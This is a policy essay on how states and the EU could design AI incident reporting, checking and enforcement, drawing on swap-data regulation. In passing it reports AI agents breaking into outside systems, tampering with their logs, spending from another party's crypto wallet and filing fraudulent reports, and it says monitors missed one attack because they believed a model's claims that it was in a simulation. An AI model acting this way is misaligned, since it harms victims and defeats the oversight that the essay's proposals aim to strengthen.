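Companies are easy to identify, because an AI developer can use an LEI just as a bank does. A model needs a new kind of code because its trade name is too vague. A developer may update a model without renaming it, or run it with different instructions, tools and safeguards. OpenAI's tests showed that such changes in setup can greatly change what a model does. A report should therefore give one code for the model's weights and another for the setup around them.

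A developer could identify the weights by a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. If two reports give the same hash, they concern exactly the same model. A victim who recovers the file of an open-weight model could calculate the hash too. But a slightly compressed copy of a model behaves almost identically and has a different hash. So the state should issue each model a permanent number and link that number to the number of the model it came from, while the developer keeps the hashes in its records.

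An agent is harder to name because it may exist for only a few minutes. The practical unit is the run, meaning one copy of a model working on one task. A developer can number each run in its logs and record which person or other agent started it. For an attack like the one in July, OpenAI would report how many agents took part and where to find their logs, instead of filling in 700 forms. The developer's network could also attach the run number to every request an agent sends to an outside system, so a company like Cedar, the supplier in the earlier example, could quote it when complaining. But the agents that matter most, those that escape by an unmonitored route, would carry no number.

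The state needs a rule on what counts as a single incident. Swap regulators faced a similar problem with butterfly trades, which combine three swaps of different lengths at a single price. Some trading platforms reported a butterfly as three trades and others as one, and the rules allowed both. Giving one identification number to all the actions that share a cause would prevent inconsistent counting, but developers often learn the cause late. Officials must therefore be able to merge two numbers or split one, and they must keep the old numbers on file so that earlier reports can still be matched to the right incident.

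Unlike a UTI, the incident number should also contain nothing that identifies the company, so that it can stay in anonymous data. California and New York can then each publish an anonymous list of incidents, and readers can see which incidents appear on both.

### What existing templates ask for

Three organisations have written templates that a state could adopt. Dixon and Frase (2025) explain theirs most thoroughly in *AI Incidents*, a follow-up to their case for using several kinds of reporter. They drew on existing AI incident databases and the industries they had already studied to produce a list of about 30 items, including seven types of harm, seven measures of severity, the safeguards already in place, and documents that describe the model and its training data. Their template would cover near misses but not mere hazards, because reports on every unsafe condition could overwhelm the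 system.

Dixon and Frase think simple, practical categories will bring in more data than sophisticated ones, but their list is rather long for a company in the middle of an emergency. It asks for an ethical impact assessment, for instance, though they accept that this can come only afterwards. The list suits the full report that follows an investigation better than the first warning. Its main part also has no common incident number, so officials might struggle to match the detailed reports it would produce.

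The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, but only seven are mandatory. That is a good compromise for comparing incidents across countries and industries. A state could also make a small core of criteria mandatory, even if it chose different ones.

The European Commission has separate templates for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The template for general-purpose models follows the EU's code of practice and has fields for the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response and the root cause. It is the closest of the three organisations' templates to what a regulator of frontier models needs, because it concentrates on what the model did. California's short form is the easiest to complete, but an official who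 received it would have to call the developer to find out which model was involved.

### The offices that receive the reports

A good form is useless if nobody at the other end understands it. The table sets out the main recipients as of December 2026.

| Recipient | Relevant skills | Whom it can share reports with |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Runs disaster response and the state's cybersecurity centre; no history of testing AI models | The legislature, the governor, federal officials and state agencies |
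| New York's Department of Financial Services | Has taken 72-hour notices of cyber incidents from banks and insurers since 2017; its AI office is new | Its rules could settle this |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and employs technical specialists | EU authorities, and foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement |
| US federal government | NIST tests models and writes standards; CISA and the NSA know cybersecurity | Undecided, as there is no permanent recipient |

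California's choice of an emergency office makes sense for ongoing incidents, since the office already knows how to reach the police, hospitals and utilities at night. It makes less sense for the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, because judging a developer's argument that its model is safe takes people who have built or tested such models. The office could hire a few of them or borrow them from a university. If it does neither, it may file the summaries without assessing them.

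New York has the opposite strengths. Its department is used to examining companies and can write detailed rules. The developer fees in the act as first signed would also protect the AI office's budget from other demands on state funds. But experience supervising banks does not prepare officials to judge whether an AI agent's attempt to edit its own logs is alarming.

The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with a public record of challenging a frontier developer's report, which OpenAI sent about Hugging Face. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act.

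At the federal level, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a reporting hub, probably at NIST, that would take reports from companies, researchers and the public and keep sensitive details within government. NIST has the technical knowledge but is not a regulator. Companies may therefore be more candid with it, but it could do little if they didn't report. Wei and Heim treat whether the recipient is a regulator as one of the main design choices. The task force's deadline of mid-February 2027 gives the administration a chance to pick a permanent recipient before the new state systems develop separate practices.

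Sharing needs attention now because its gaps resemble those in swap data in 2015. California's list of permitted recipients does not clearly include regulators in New York or Illinois, let alone Brussels or Canberra. The AI Office can share confidential reports abroad only under a signed agreement, and negotiating one during an attack would take too long. The states and the AI Office should sign standing agreements in 2027, and the states should change their laws where necessary. Until then, the developer can send every authority the same notice, listing all the recipients.

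Each office also needs a named person who must read a new report within hours. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An office could test itself at little cost by writing up an old case as three differently worded reports from a developer, a customer and a victim, mixing them with routine filings, and seeing whether its staff notice that the three describe one incident. The CFTC didn't discover that it couldn't find the Whale until 70 dealers had built their systems. New York could run such a test before it finishes its rules.

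### A short first notice

Ten fields would be enough for a first notice. The right-hand column shows how OpenAI could fill them in for the July attack, using what it now knows.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Incident number, and numbers of related reports | Issued by the first authority to hear of it |
| 2. Reporter's LEI and role, and a contact who answers at any hour | OpenAI, developer |
| 3. Numbers of the models involved | An internal research model; GPT-5.6 Sol |
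| 4. Setting, tools and safeguards | A hacking test, with many usual safeguards off |
| 5. Times of the first known event, discovery and report | 8 July; 20 July; 21 July |
| 6. Whether it is still going on | No |
| 7. What the model did, chosen from a short list, with up to 200 words of explanation | Broke into an outside company's systems |
| 8. Who or what it affected, and in which country | Hugging Face, United States |
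| 9. Known harm | Copied private data; no known injury |
| 10. Other authorities told | EU AI Office |

Every field should accept "not yet known" but never a blank. The derivatives regulators found that an empty field could mean the firm had forgotten it, didn't know the answer or thought the question was optional. Field 5 also lets officials calculate how long each developer takes to notice its own incidents, which none of the deadlines in the state laws measures.

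The case for asking for more is that serious AI incidents are rare, so a state should learn all it can from each one. An AI regulator with six incidents needs to know more about each than a swap regulator needs to know about each of millions of trades. Details also disappear when companies delete logs and engineers change jobs.

This argument supports making developers preserve evidence more strongly than it supports making them send it all. A developer could keep its logs, test results and model files, as banks keep their records of swaps, while the state decides what to request. Sending everything at once would slow the warning, and a state office that held detailed accounts of how agents break into networks would be an attractive target for hackers. O'Malia raised a similar concern in 2013, when he said the CFTC's safeguards for traders' confidential data were inadequate.

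Extra fields also take time to read. Tarbert defended the 2020 cuts by saying that "more data does not necessarily mean better information", and CSET's *AI Incident Collection* likewise advises collectors to know why they want each piece of data and to budget for maintaining the collection. Before adding an eleventh field, an office should be able to name a decision that the answer could change. The country, for example, determines which government to call, while the size of the model's training data wouldn't change a decision, at least on the first day.

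## Detecting reports that never arrive

A state office needs evidence beyond the notices it receives to detect reports that were due but that developers never sent. The table lists seven ways to get this evidence, in rough order of cost. The last takes only a minute to calculate, but it depends on a second source of incident reports, which somebody has to run and pay for.

| Method | What the regulator needs | What it can still miss | Use for AI |
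|---|---|---|---|
| Register | A list of everyone who should report | Firms missing from the list | Good, because there are few large developers |
| Nil return | A fixed filing date | Incidents the firm has not noticed | Good, if the firm also says where it looked |
| Alarm for a sudden drop | A steady flow of reports | Firms that never reported much | Poor for incidents, good for monitoring counts |
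| Pairing | A second party that also reports | Events that both parties leave out | Only for incidents that reach an outsider |
| Independent total | A count from another source | Which events are missing | Limited, because nobody has a full count |
| Log audit | Complete records and a way to search them | Anything the firm did not record | The best method for internal incidents |
| Statistical estimate | Two separate channels with matched records | Incidents that one channel can never see | Rough |

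### Registers and nil returns

With a register, the office can give each developer a row and each due date a column. The day after a due date, it calls any developer whose cell is empty. This takes almost no work with ten developers, but it is harder in derivatives. A presentation of ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026) counts 184,000 parties that reported contracts under EMIR, which leaves out any company that should have reported and never did. To find such a company, a regulator has to look for its name in other firms' records, for example as the other party to a bank's swaps.

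An AI office has the same difficulty with a developer it doesn't know about. New York's registration rule helps only if the developer registers, so the office should also check its list of registered developers against public model-hosting sites and any reports from cloud providers.

A developer with nothing to report fills its cell with a nil return, but a nil return made in good faith can still be wrong. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The latest four were all from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it. If a return for April to June had been due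 on 15 July, OpenAI could honestly have left out the three incidents it had not yet discovered.

The return should therefore describe the search as well as the result. Compare two invented returns for the same quarter:

- Developer A: "No incidents."
- Developer B: "No incidents found in 40 million agent runs. Automated monitors covered 31 million of them. Staff reviewed 2,600 alerts."

An official can ask Developer B about the 9 million runs that nobody monitored, but would find nothing to ask about in Developer A's return. A developer should also have to amend an old return when it finds an incident from the quarter it covers.

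### Deutsche Bank's "slow week"

On Saturday 16 April 2016, Deutsche Bank moved its swap reporting to a backup system to upgrade the main one. The backup contained corrupt files. When staff switched back, they carried those files into the main system and shut it down too. The bank could not report swaps in several asset classes until about 21 April. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the bank's disaster recovery plan was useless because its first step was to switch to the backup.

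A total outage at a large dealer is easy to spot, but a second failure, in July, was less obvious. Staff disconnected the server that sent the bank's currency swap messages, updated it, and didn't reconnect it. The system produced an error message, but the software overrode it because nobody had marked that type of error for a manager's attention. Staff noticed that message volumes were unusually low and assumed it was a "slow week". They found the fault about five days after the update. The bank had still not sent the missing messages when the CFTC sued it on 18 August.

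These findings appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020). The bank settled without admitting or denying them.

The repository could have used an alarm to test the staff's explanation. Suppose a dealer normally sends 20,000 messages a day about currency swaps and 80,000 about other swaps. If the currency messages stop, the dealer's total falls by a fifth, which could happen on any quiet day. An alarm that counted currency messages separately would detect a fall to zero. The repository can also compare the dealer with others. If volumes are down at all of them, it is probably a slow week, but a drop at only one dealer probably means something has broken.

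When firms must update each trade regularly, a repository can also flag a single trade whose updates have stopped. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) found between 4 million and 11 million open derivatives, depending on the date, whose valuations were more than a month old, although firms had to update them daily. Hundreds of thousands had last received a valuation between 2015 and 2018. Many of these trades had probably ended without anyone telling the repository. A register of AI models would allow the same check, and its operator should contact the developer about any entry that nobody has updated for six months.

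Reportable AI incidents are too rare for a drop in their number to show that reports are missing, but a developer's monitors produce plenty of data every day. Suppose a monitor usually flags 200,000 of 10 million weekly runs (2%) for a closer look. If it flags only 3,000 one week, it has very likely stopped working, whether or not any of the runs contained a serious incident. The developer could report these counts weekly and note any changes to the monitor or the mix of tasks, since either could also cause a drop.

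### What Europe finds by pairing

Because the EU generally makes both parties report a derivative, a repository can look for trades with only one report. It needs three matching pieces of information to form a pair: the codes of the two parties and the code of the trade. In 2020 the paired share of open derivatives rose from about 40% to 53%. That still left about 47%, or some 20 million, unpaired at the end of the year. (These figures exclude trades with parties outside the European Economic Area, who had no duty to report.)

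Most of those 20 million were not missing reports. Two firms could both report a trade but give it different codes, or one could report each trade while the other reported a combined position. To estimate how many reports were missing, ESMA ignored the trade codes and counted how many open derivatives each firm reported against each other firm. If one firm reported some and the other reported none, ESMA counted those derivatives as potentially not reported.

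The table shows how this works for an invented bank, A, and three of its trading partners.

| Pair | A reports | The other firm reports | Potentially not reported | Separate measure of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 999 |
| A and C | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| A and D, with 50 real trades | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this measure, 3.2 million to 3.7 million open derivatives were potentially missing a report on any given date in 2020, or 8–9% of those that could have had a pair. The regulator still had one side's report of each. The separate measure, for pairs like A and B where both firms report but disagree on the number, added another 2.5 million to 3 million.

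The estimate could be too high if firm A reported contracts it didn't have to, or if the two firms' countries defined a derivative differently. It could also be too low, because it counts none of B's 999 missing reports and neither measure can detect the 50 trades that A and D both left out. ESMA said it could not make a definitive estimate.

The data have improved a lot since then. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), the share of unpaired reports fell from around 30% in mid-2024 to about 10–12% by the end of 2025. The gap between the numbers of trades that two firms report with each other shrank by a similar amount. ESMA did not publish a new estimate of unreported derivatives, and the 2025 indicator may not measure quite the same thing as the 2020 pairing rate, so these figures don't show that missing reports fell by three quarters. The EU also introduced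 a common electronic format in 2024, which would have helped firms' existing reports match even if no firm had begun reporting trades it previously left out.

Pairing also gives regulators a list of firms to contact. In the latest exercise, ESMA asked 18 national authorities to raise 228 reporting problems with 86 firms. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of the 228 cases.

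AI incidents rarely come with a second report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in. Even a victim with complete records may not recognise an incident in them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the State Department had received all 20 of the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted, one in May and 19 in August. The department still needed Anthropic to tell it where they had come from.

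In one of the hacking tests, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 machines had already downloaded and run it. PyPI thus had a record of the package, and Anthropic had a record of the model that wrote it. An AI office could get more from such records by asking PyPI and similar services for a monthly list of malicious uploads and requiring developers to check it against their agents' logs.

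### Totals from another source

A regulator can also compare the reports it receives with somebody else's count. A clearing house knows how many cleared swaps are open, and a bank's published accounts give a rough total for its whole portfolio. A large difference shows that something is wrong, but not which trade is missing.

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas of AI with a good count of incidents. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and to report each year how far the cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with a public database of AI incidents that relies on media coverage. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions.

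The database was also a poor guide to which months had the most crashes. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Unlike the other list, the database includes some crashes outside California and some in cars with a human supervisor, but those should have made its count higher. A regulator who relied on the news to check developers' reports would miss most incidents in the same way.

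Readers also need the mileage figures to tell whether the cars were getting safer or driving less. Media-reported incidents stayed roughly level while the cars drove further, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although Abraham and colleagues could not rule out chance.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to mileage is probably the number of runs in which a model can act on outside systems. Suppose two developers each have 100 million such runs in a year. One reports 40 cases of an agent getting past a restriction, and the other reports two. The second may have safer models or weaker monitoring. An official couldn't tell which from the numbers, but would know whom to question. Developers would supply their own run counts, as car companies supply their own mileage, and an auditor could check the counts against computing bills.

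Regulators can get much of the full list of swaps from banks and clearing houses, but nobody, including the developers, has a complete list of AI incidents.

### Searching a developer's logs

Many incidents leave traces only in a developer's logs, so someone has to search those logs to find them. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found its three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic could have found the April incident months earlier if it had searched its logs sooner.

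Anthropic later explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, or records of what a model did in each run, from runs that also had internet access. Staff identified them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

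An auditor who read a random sample of the logs would probably have missed all three incidents in the first search, because they involved only six of the 141,006 runs. Reading 1,000 runs at random would have given the auditor about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000.

An audit should therefore test the developer's search. The auditor could hide a few staged break-ins among the logs and see whether the search finds them, then run a different search over the same logs. The auditor should also ask how many cases remained at each stage, which Anthropic's post lets readers see. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Three weeks later, OpenAI's public list contained 19 cases. Most of the rest may have been trivial or involved other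 companies, but without counts for each stage, an outsider can't tell how many cases a company dismissed, or why.

A law that wants these searches to work needs to impose three duties on developers.

Reporting deadlines start at discovery, so an undetected incident never triggers one. The law should therefore require monitoring of every run in which a model can act on outside systems, including training and testing runs. Forlini reported that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all such training and evaluation traffic only after its incidents.

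Automated monitors also make mistakes. When an OpenAI model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, the AI system that graded its work did not consistently treat this as a problem. On 6 October, another automated OpenAI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. Anthropic tested some new monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack because they accepted as true the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. At least one monitor should therefore ignore a model's explanations and check its actions, for example in its network traffic.

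People also notice problems, and they need somewhere to report them. In September, OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Such a process might have helped the staff who saw the agents' message board in May.

**Keeping logs.** Anthropic found its January incident in August, and would have lost the evidence if it had deleted its logs after six months. Two years seems a sensible minimum, and a developer should keep anything connected with an open investigation for longer. Storage costs money, and customers have good reason to object if a company keeps their conversations for two years, so for customers' runs the developer could keep only the agent's actions on outside systems, with the time and the run number. It should store all logs where its models can't change them, since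 OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their logs.

**Searching past records.** Anthropic searched its records because a competitor had published, and a law could require other developers to do the same. When one developer reports a new kind of incident, the office would send a short description to every other developer on its register. Each would have 30 days to search the past year's logs and report what it found, or file a nil return listing the records it searched. Thirty days should be enough for a first answer, since Anthropic found three incidents in a day. The January incident shows why developers should also have to correct that answer later.

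Small developers would need a narrower duty, perhaps limited to agents with internet access. But searching only when another company reports something new takes less work than constantly looking for every possible failure.

### Estimating how many incidents nobody has reported

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If 40% of a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, works for incident reports if there are two separate ways to find out about incidents.

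Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year. An independent channel, such as a hotline for victims and businesses that use AI, finds 30. Officials compare the lists and find 12 incidents on both. The developers therefore reported 12 of the hotline's 30 incidents, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Officials know of only 58 incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so by this estimate another 42 have gone unreported. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

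1. Both channels cover the same kinds of incident, in the same place and period.
2. Officials match the lists correctly. If they recognise only eight of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 150.
3. Appearing on one list does not change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. If developers report an incident because a victim has already called the hotline, the overlap grows and the estimate falls.
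4. In at least one of the channels, every incident has the same chance of appearing.

The fourth assumption is almost certainly false for AI. An agent that takes down a hospital's website will probably show up in both channels, while one that quietly reads a supplier's files may show up in neither. The next table separates these two kinds of incident. The column totals officials can see are the same as before, but there are really 170 incidents.

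| Kind of incident | Real number | Developers report | Hotline finds | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Obscure | 150 | 25 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 170 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100, which is 70 too low. The developers reported 15 of the 20 conspicuous incidents, but only 25 of the 150 obscure ones. Nine of the 12 shared incidents are conspicuous, which makes the developers' reporting look more complete than it is.

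If officials can sort the incidents into the two kinds, they can estimate each separately: 15 × 12 / 9 = 20 and 25 × 18 / 3 = 150. The second estimate is fragile because it depends on only three shared incidents. It would be 225 with two and about 113 with four. A standard correction for small samples lowers the simple estimate of 100 to 97, with a 95% range of about 65 to 129 if all the assumptions hold. An office that publishes such an estimate should also publish the range and say that the true number is probably higher.

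European regulators could apply the same formula to swaps, treating each party's reports as one channel. In the earlier example of 1,000 swaps between banks that each miss 5%, each side reports 950 swaps, and about 902 are reported by both. The formula gives a total of about 1,000, which includes the few swaps that neither bank reported. It would still miss any swaps that both banks wrongly treated as exempt.

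For AI, the equivalent blind spot is anything that happens entirely inside a developer. A hotline for outsiders will never receive a report of it, so the formula doesn't count it, however many incidents the hotline handles. The developer could instead compare two of its own monitors, one that reads the model's reasoning and another that checks network traffic, but both may miss the same incidents. Anthropic's two searches found three and four serious incidents, with three in common. From these counts, the formula gives a total of four, which suggests that the two searches together missed nothing. That is weak reassurance, because the numbers are tiny and both searches used AI to look for much the same signs.

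An AI office needs a different method to estimate how many incidents a developer will find later. Abraham and colleagues adjusted their count of self-driving incidents for late reports, because incidents reached the media database an average of 170 days after they happened. The office could make a similar adjustment using amended nil returns. If a developer has usually found 25% of its incidents by the time a return is due, a return that lists two suggests a total of about eight. The office would need several quarters of amendments before it could trust this estimate, and would have to start again whenever the developer changed its monitoring, as OpenAI has just done.

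## Making firms report and correct their errors

If a developer finds an embarrassing incident in its own logs and nobody else knows about it, the developer faces no immediate consequences for staying silent. A reporting law has to make silence worse for the developer than reporting, and California's maximum fine of $1 million does little to achieve this.

### When silence is cheaper

Let *p* be the chance that the state discovers an incident the company hid, *F* the fine for hiding it, and *C* the cost of reporting it. If the company thinks only about money, the fine is enough to make it report when

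*p* × *F* > *C*

National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives the act's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general enforces. Suppose a developer would spend $60,000 of staff time on a report and sees a 2% chance that the report will leak and cost it $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The risk of a leak adds $2 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $2.06 million. If the state discovers one hidden incident in ten, the expected fine for not reporting is $100,000. Even if discovery were certain, the fine would be less than half the expected cost of reporting.

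But a company that gets caught faces lawsuits and lost customers as well as the fine. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of $10.1 million, only $100,000 of it from the fine, so the company does better to report. If the state published every report, though, reporting would cost about $100 million and the company would keep quiet. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a state with small fines should put most of its effort into finding hidden incidents and keeping the reports it receives confidential.

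The fine matters more for minor incidents that nobody would sue over. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine is an expected loss of $100,000, which gives a firm good reason to spend $60,000 on paperwork to avoid it.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Under its AI Act, the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

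### What firms paid for missing reports

In 2015 CFTC staff issued an advisory about persistent failures in swap reporting. That September the agency fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million for failing to report cancelled swaps properly from January 2013 to July 2015. The failure led to between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of errors and omissions. The fine would work out to $25 per error or omission if there were 100,000 of them.

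The CFTC's 2015 order did not fix the bank's systems. Seven months later they broke down in the outage of April 2016, and the CFTC said many of the resulting failures violated the order. This time a court appointed an outside monitor, and the bank eventually paid $9 million.

Penalties grew over time. In September 2023, more than ten years after dealers began reporting swaps, the CFTC ordered swap dealers owned by Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Bank of America to pay $30 million, $15 million and $8 million, respectively, for reporting failures and other violations.

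Smaller firms have paid much less. In January 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Infinox, a trading firm, £99,200 for failing to send 46,053 transaction reports between October 2022 and March 2023. The unreported trades were in contracts for difference on single shares, which let a client bet on a share's price without owning the share, much as Archegos did with swaps. The authority found the discrepancy before the firm reported it.

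Infinox was fined about £2.15 per missing report. In ISDA's survey of European derivatives reporting, the smaller firms said they spent an average of €9.07 to report each transaction. The two figures come from different reporting regimes, and most of a firm's reporting costs are fixed, so Infinox would not have saved €9 each time it left out a trade. Still, a fine that small gives a firm little reason to spend more on a better system.

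Most firms report because sending one more message costs a dealer almost nothing once it has built a reporting system. Missing reports usually result from software faults or misread rules, and seldom from a decision to hide something. Larger fines reduce these unintentional failures only if they make firms look for their own mistakes.

### Checking the database against the books

Under the CFTC's 2011 rules, repositories sent the data for many swaps to both parties and treated it as correct if neither objected within 48 hours. A firm could therefore be counted as having confirmed its report was accurate without opening the message.

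The 2020 rules require a swap dealer or clearing house to compare the repository's record of its open swaps with its own books every 30 days. Other reporting firms must do so once a quarter, with at least two months between checks. Each firm must keep a log of its checks and the errors it finds.

The reporting party must correct an error as soon as it can, and no later than seven business days after discovering it. If it realises it will miss that deadline, it must tell the CFTC within 12 hours and include a first estimate of how far the problem extends. If the other party to the swap notices an error, it must tell the reporting party within three business days.

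The deadline for correcting an error runs from its discovery, as SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents does. But a dealer has to check for errors every 30 days, so it can't put off discovery indefinitely. The check finds swaps that are in the dealer's books but missing from the repository, though not swaps that the dealer left out of its books or that its lawyers wrongly decided were exempt.

A state could copy this rule for AI almost directly. A large developer would compare what it had told the state each month with its security tickets, its monitors' alerts and its list of models in use. It would have seven business days to correct any difference. The person who signs the comparison should have access to all three sets of records, since the OpenAI staff who saw agents reaching the internet in May did not handle the July outage.

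Since 2025 the CFTC has become more lenient with firms that break its rules. In February 2025 its enforcement division published a scale of discounts, up to 55% off the penalty, for firms that report their own violations and cooperate. In April, staff said they would refer a compliance failure to the enforcement division only if it was material, based on factors such as harm to customers or to market integrity. Many reporting failures may not be referred under this test. A missing swap report rarely hurts a customer, and its effect on the market may be impossible to judge until the regulator knows what was missing.

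### Doubts about compliance with SB 53

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She called this the primary problem with the law.

She had just said that no company met the act's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, though she may have meant those for which companies the law covers. Either way, she accused nobody in particular. But her committee had analysed the bill, and ten months after it became law she could not tell whether it was working.

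OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not classify the Hugging Face incident until the company finished its investigation. OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack three weeks earlier, so the 15-day deadline would already have passed if the incident had been reportable.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The first public accusation of a violation came in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods,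 which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The Midas Project could make its case because the framework and the model's safety report were public. Nobody outside the state government could do the same for a missing incident report, because those reports are confidential. The bill text published by the law firm Sidley Austin also exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance either. Enforcement depends on news stories, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

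Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, as Mission Local reported. The state's emergency office says the attack was not reportable, so a case under SB 53 would probably have to rest on something else, such as whether OpenAI complied with its own framework.

The office could answer part of Bauer-Kahan's question without revealing anything sensitive. It knows when each large developer's next internal-use summary is due, so it could publish a list of those developers with the date each summary was due and the date it arrived. The list would show which companies were sending nothing, though not whether the summaries were any good or whether a company had hidden an incident.

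### Rewarding and protecting employees

SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report safety risks or violations, and lets those who win a case recover their lawyers' fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices agents leaving one another messages might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

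A covered employee can report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the developer had no duty to report an incident, its silence is not a violation, so the employee would have to argue that the danger was great enough. A narrow definition of an incident therefore weakens protection for the people most likely to reveal one. The simplest fix is to protect anyone working for a developer, including contractors, who reports a reasonable belief that an agent got past its restrictions.

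Swaps regulators also pay for information. When a tip leads to CFTC penalties of more than $1 million, the informant receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. SB 53 offers no reward, and its largest single fine, $1 million, would not exceed the CFTC's threshold. An employee who reports an AI company may give up shares worth far more than $1 million, so protection from dismissal covers only part of the loss.

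### Auditors who can look inside

An outside audit doesn't depend on an employee being willing to speak up, but California does not require one. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) gave SB 53 its lowest ratings, "vague", for accountability and governance, partly because the act has no audit mandate and no dedicated regulator.

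In August 2026 the legislature passed two bills on auditing, which the governor's office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither makes a developer hire an auditor. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, summarises them:

- SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors that developers may choose to use. If someone later sues the company, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. The state must set the criteria for approving auditors by 1 May 2027.
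- AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register and meet standards of independence, starting in 2029.

The effect on liability is a sensible incentive, since an audited company can show a court that it took care but doesn't get immunity. However, the incentive will attract careful companies first, and the state most needs to inspect the less careful ones.

Singer and Ziosi's report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the thinking behind SB 53 as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues want California to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. They count how the state sorts incoming incident information among the early choices that will shape its work for years. One of the report's writers now works at the California emergency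 office that receives incident reports, which may help. Another has moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

Developers already have reporting duties and deadlines, but nobody outside them yet has a legal right to examine their logs each year. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A duty to keep logs should therefore start before the duty to audit them. Otherwise, the first auditors in Illinois could find in 2028 that a company has lawfully deleted most of its records.

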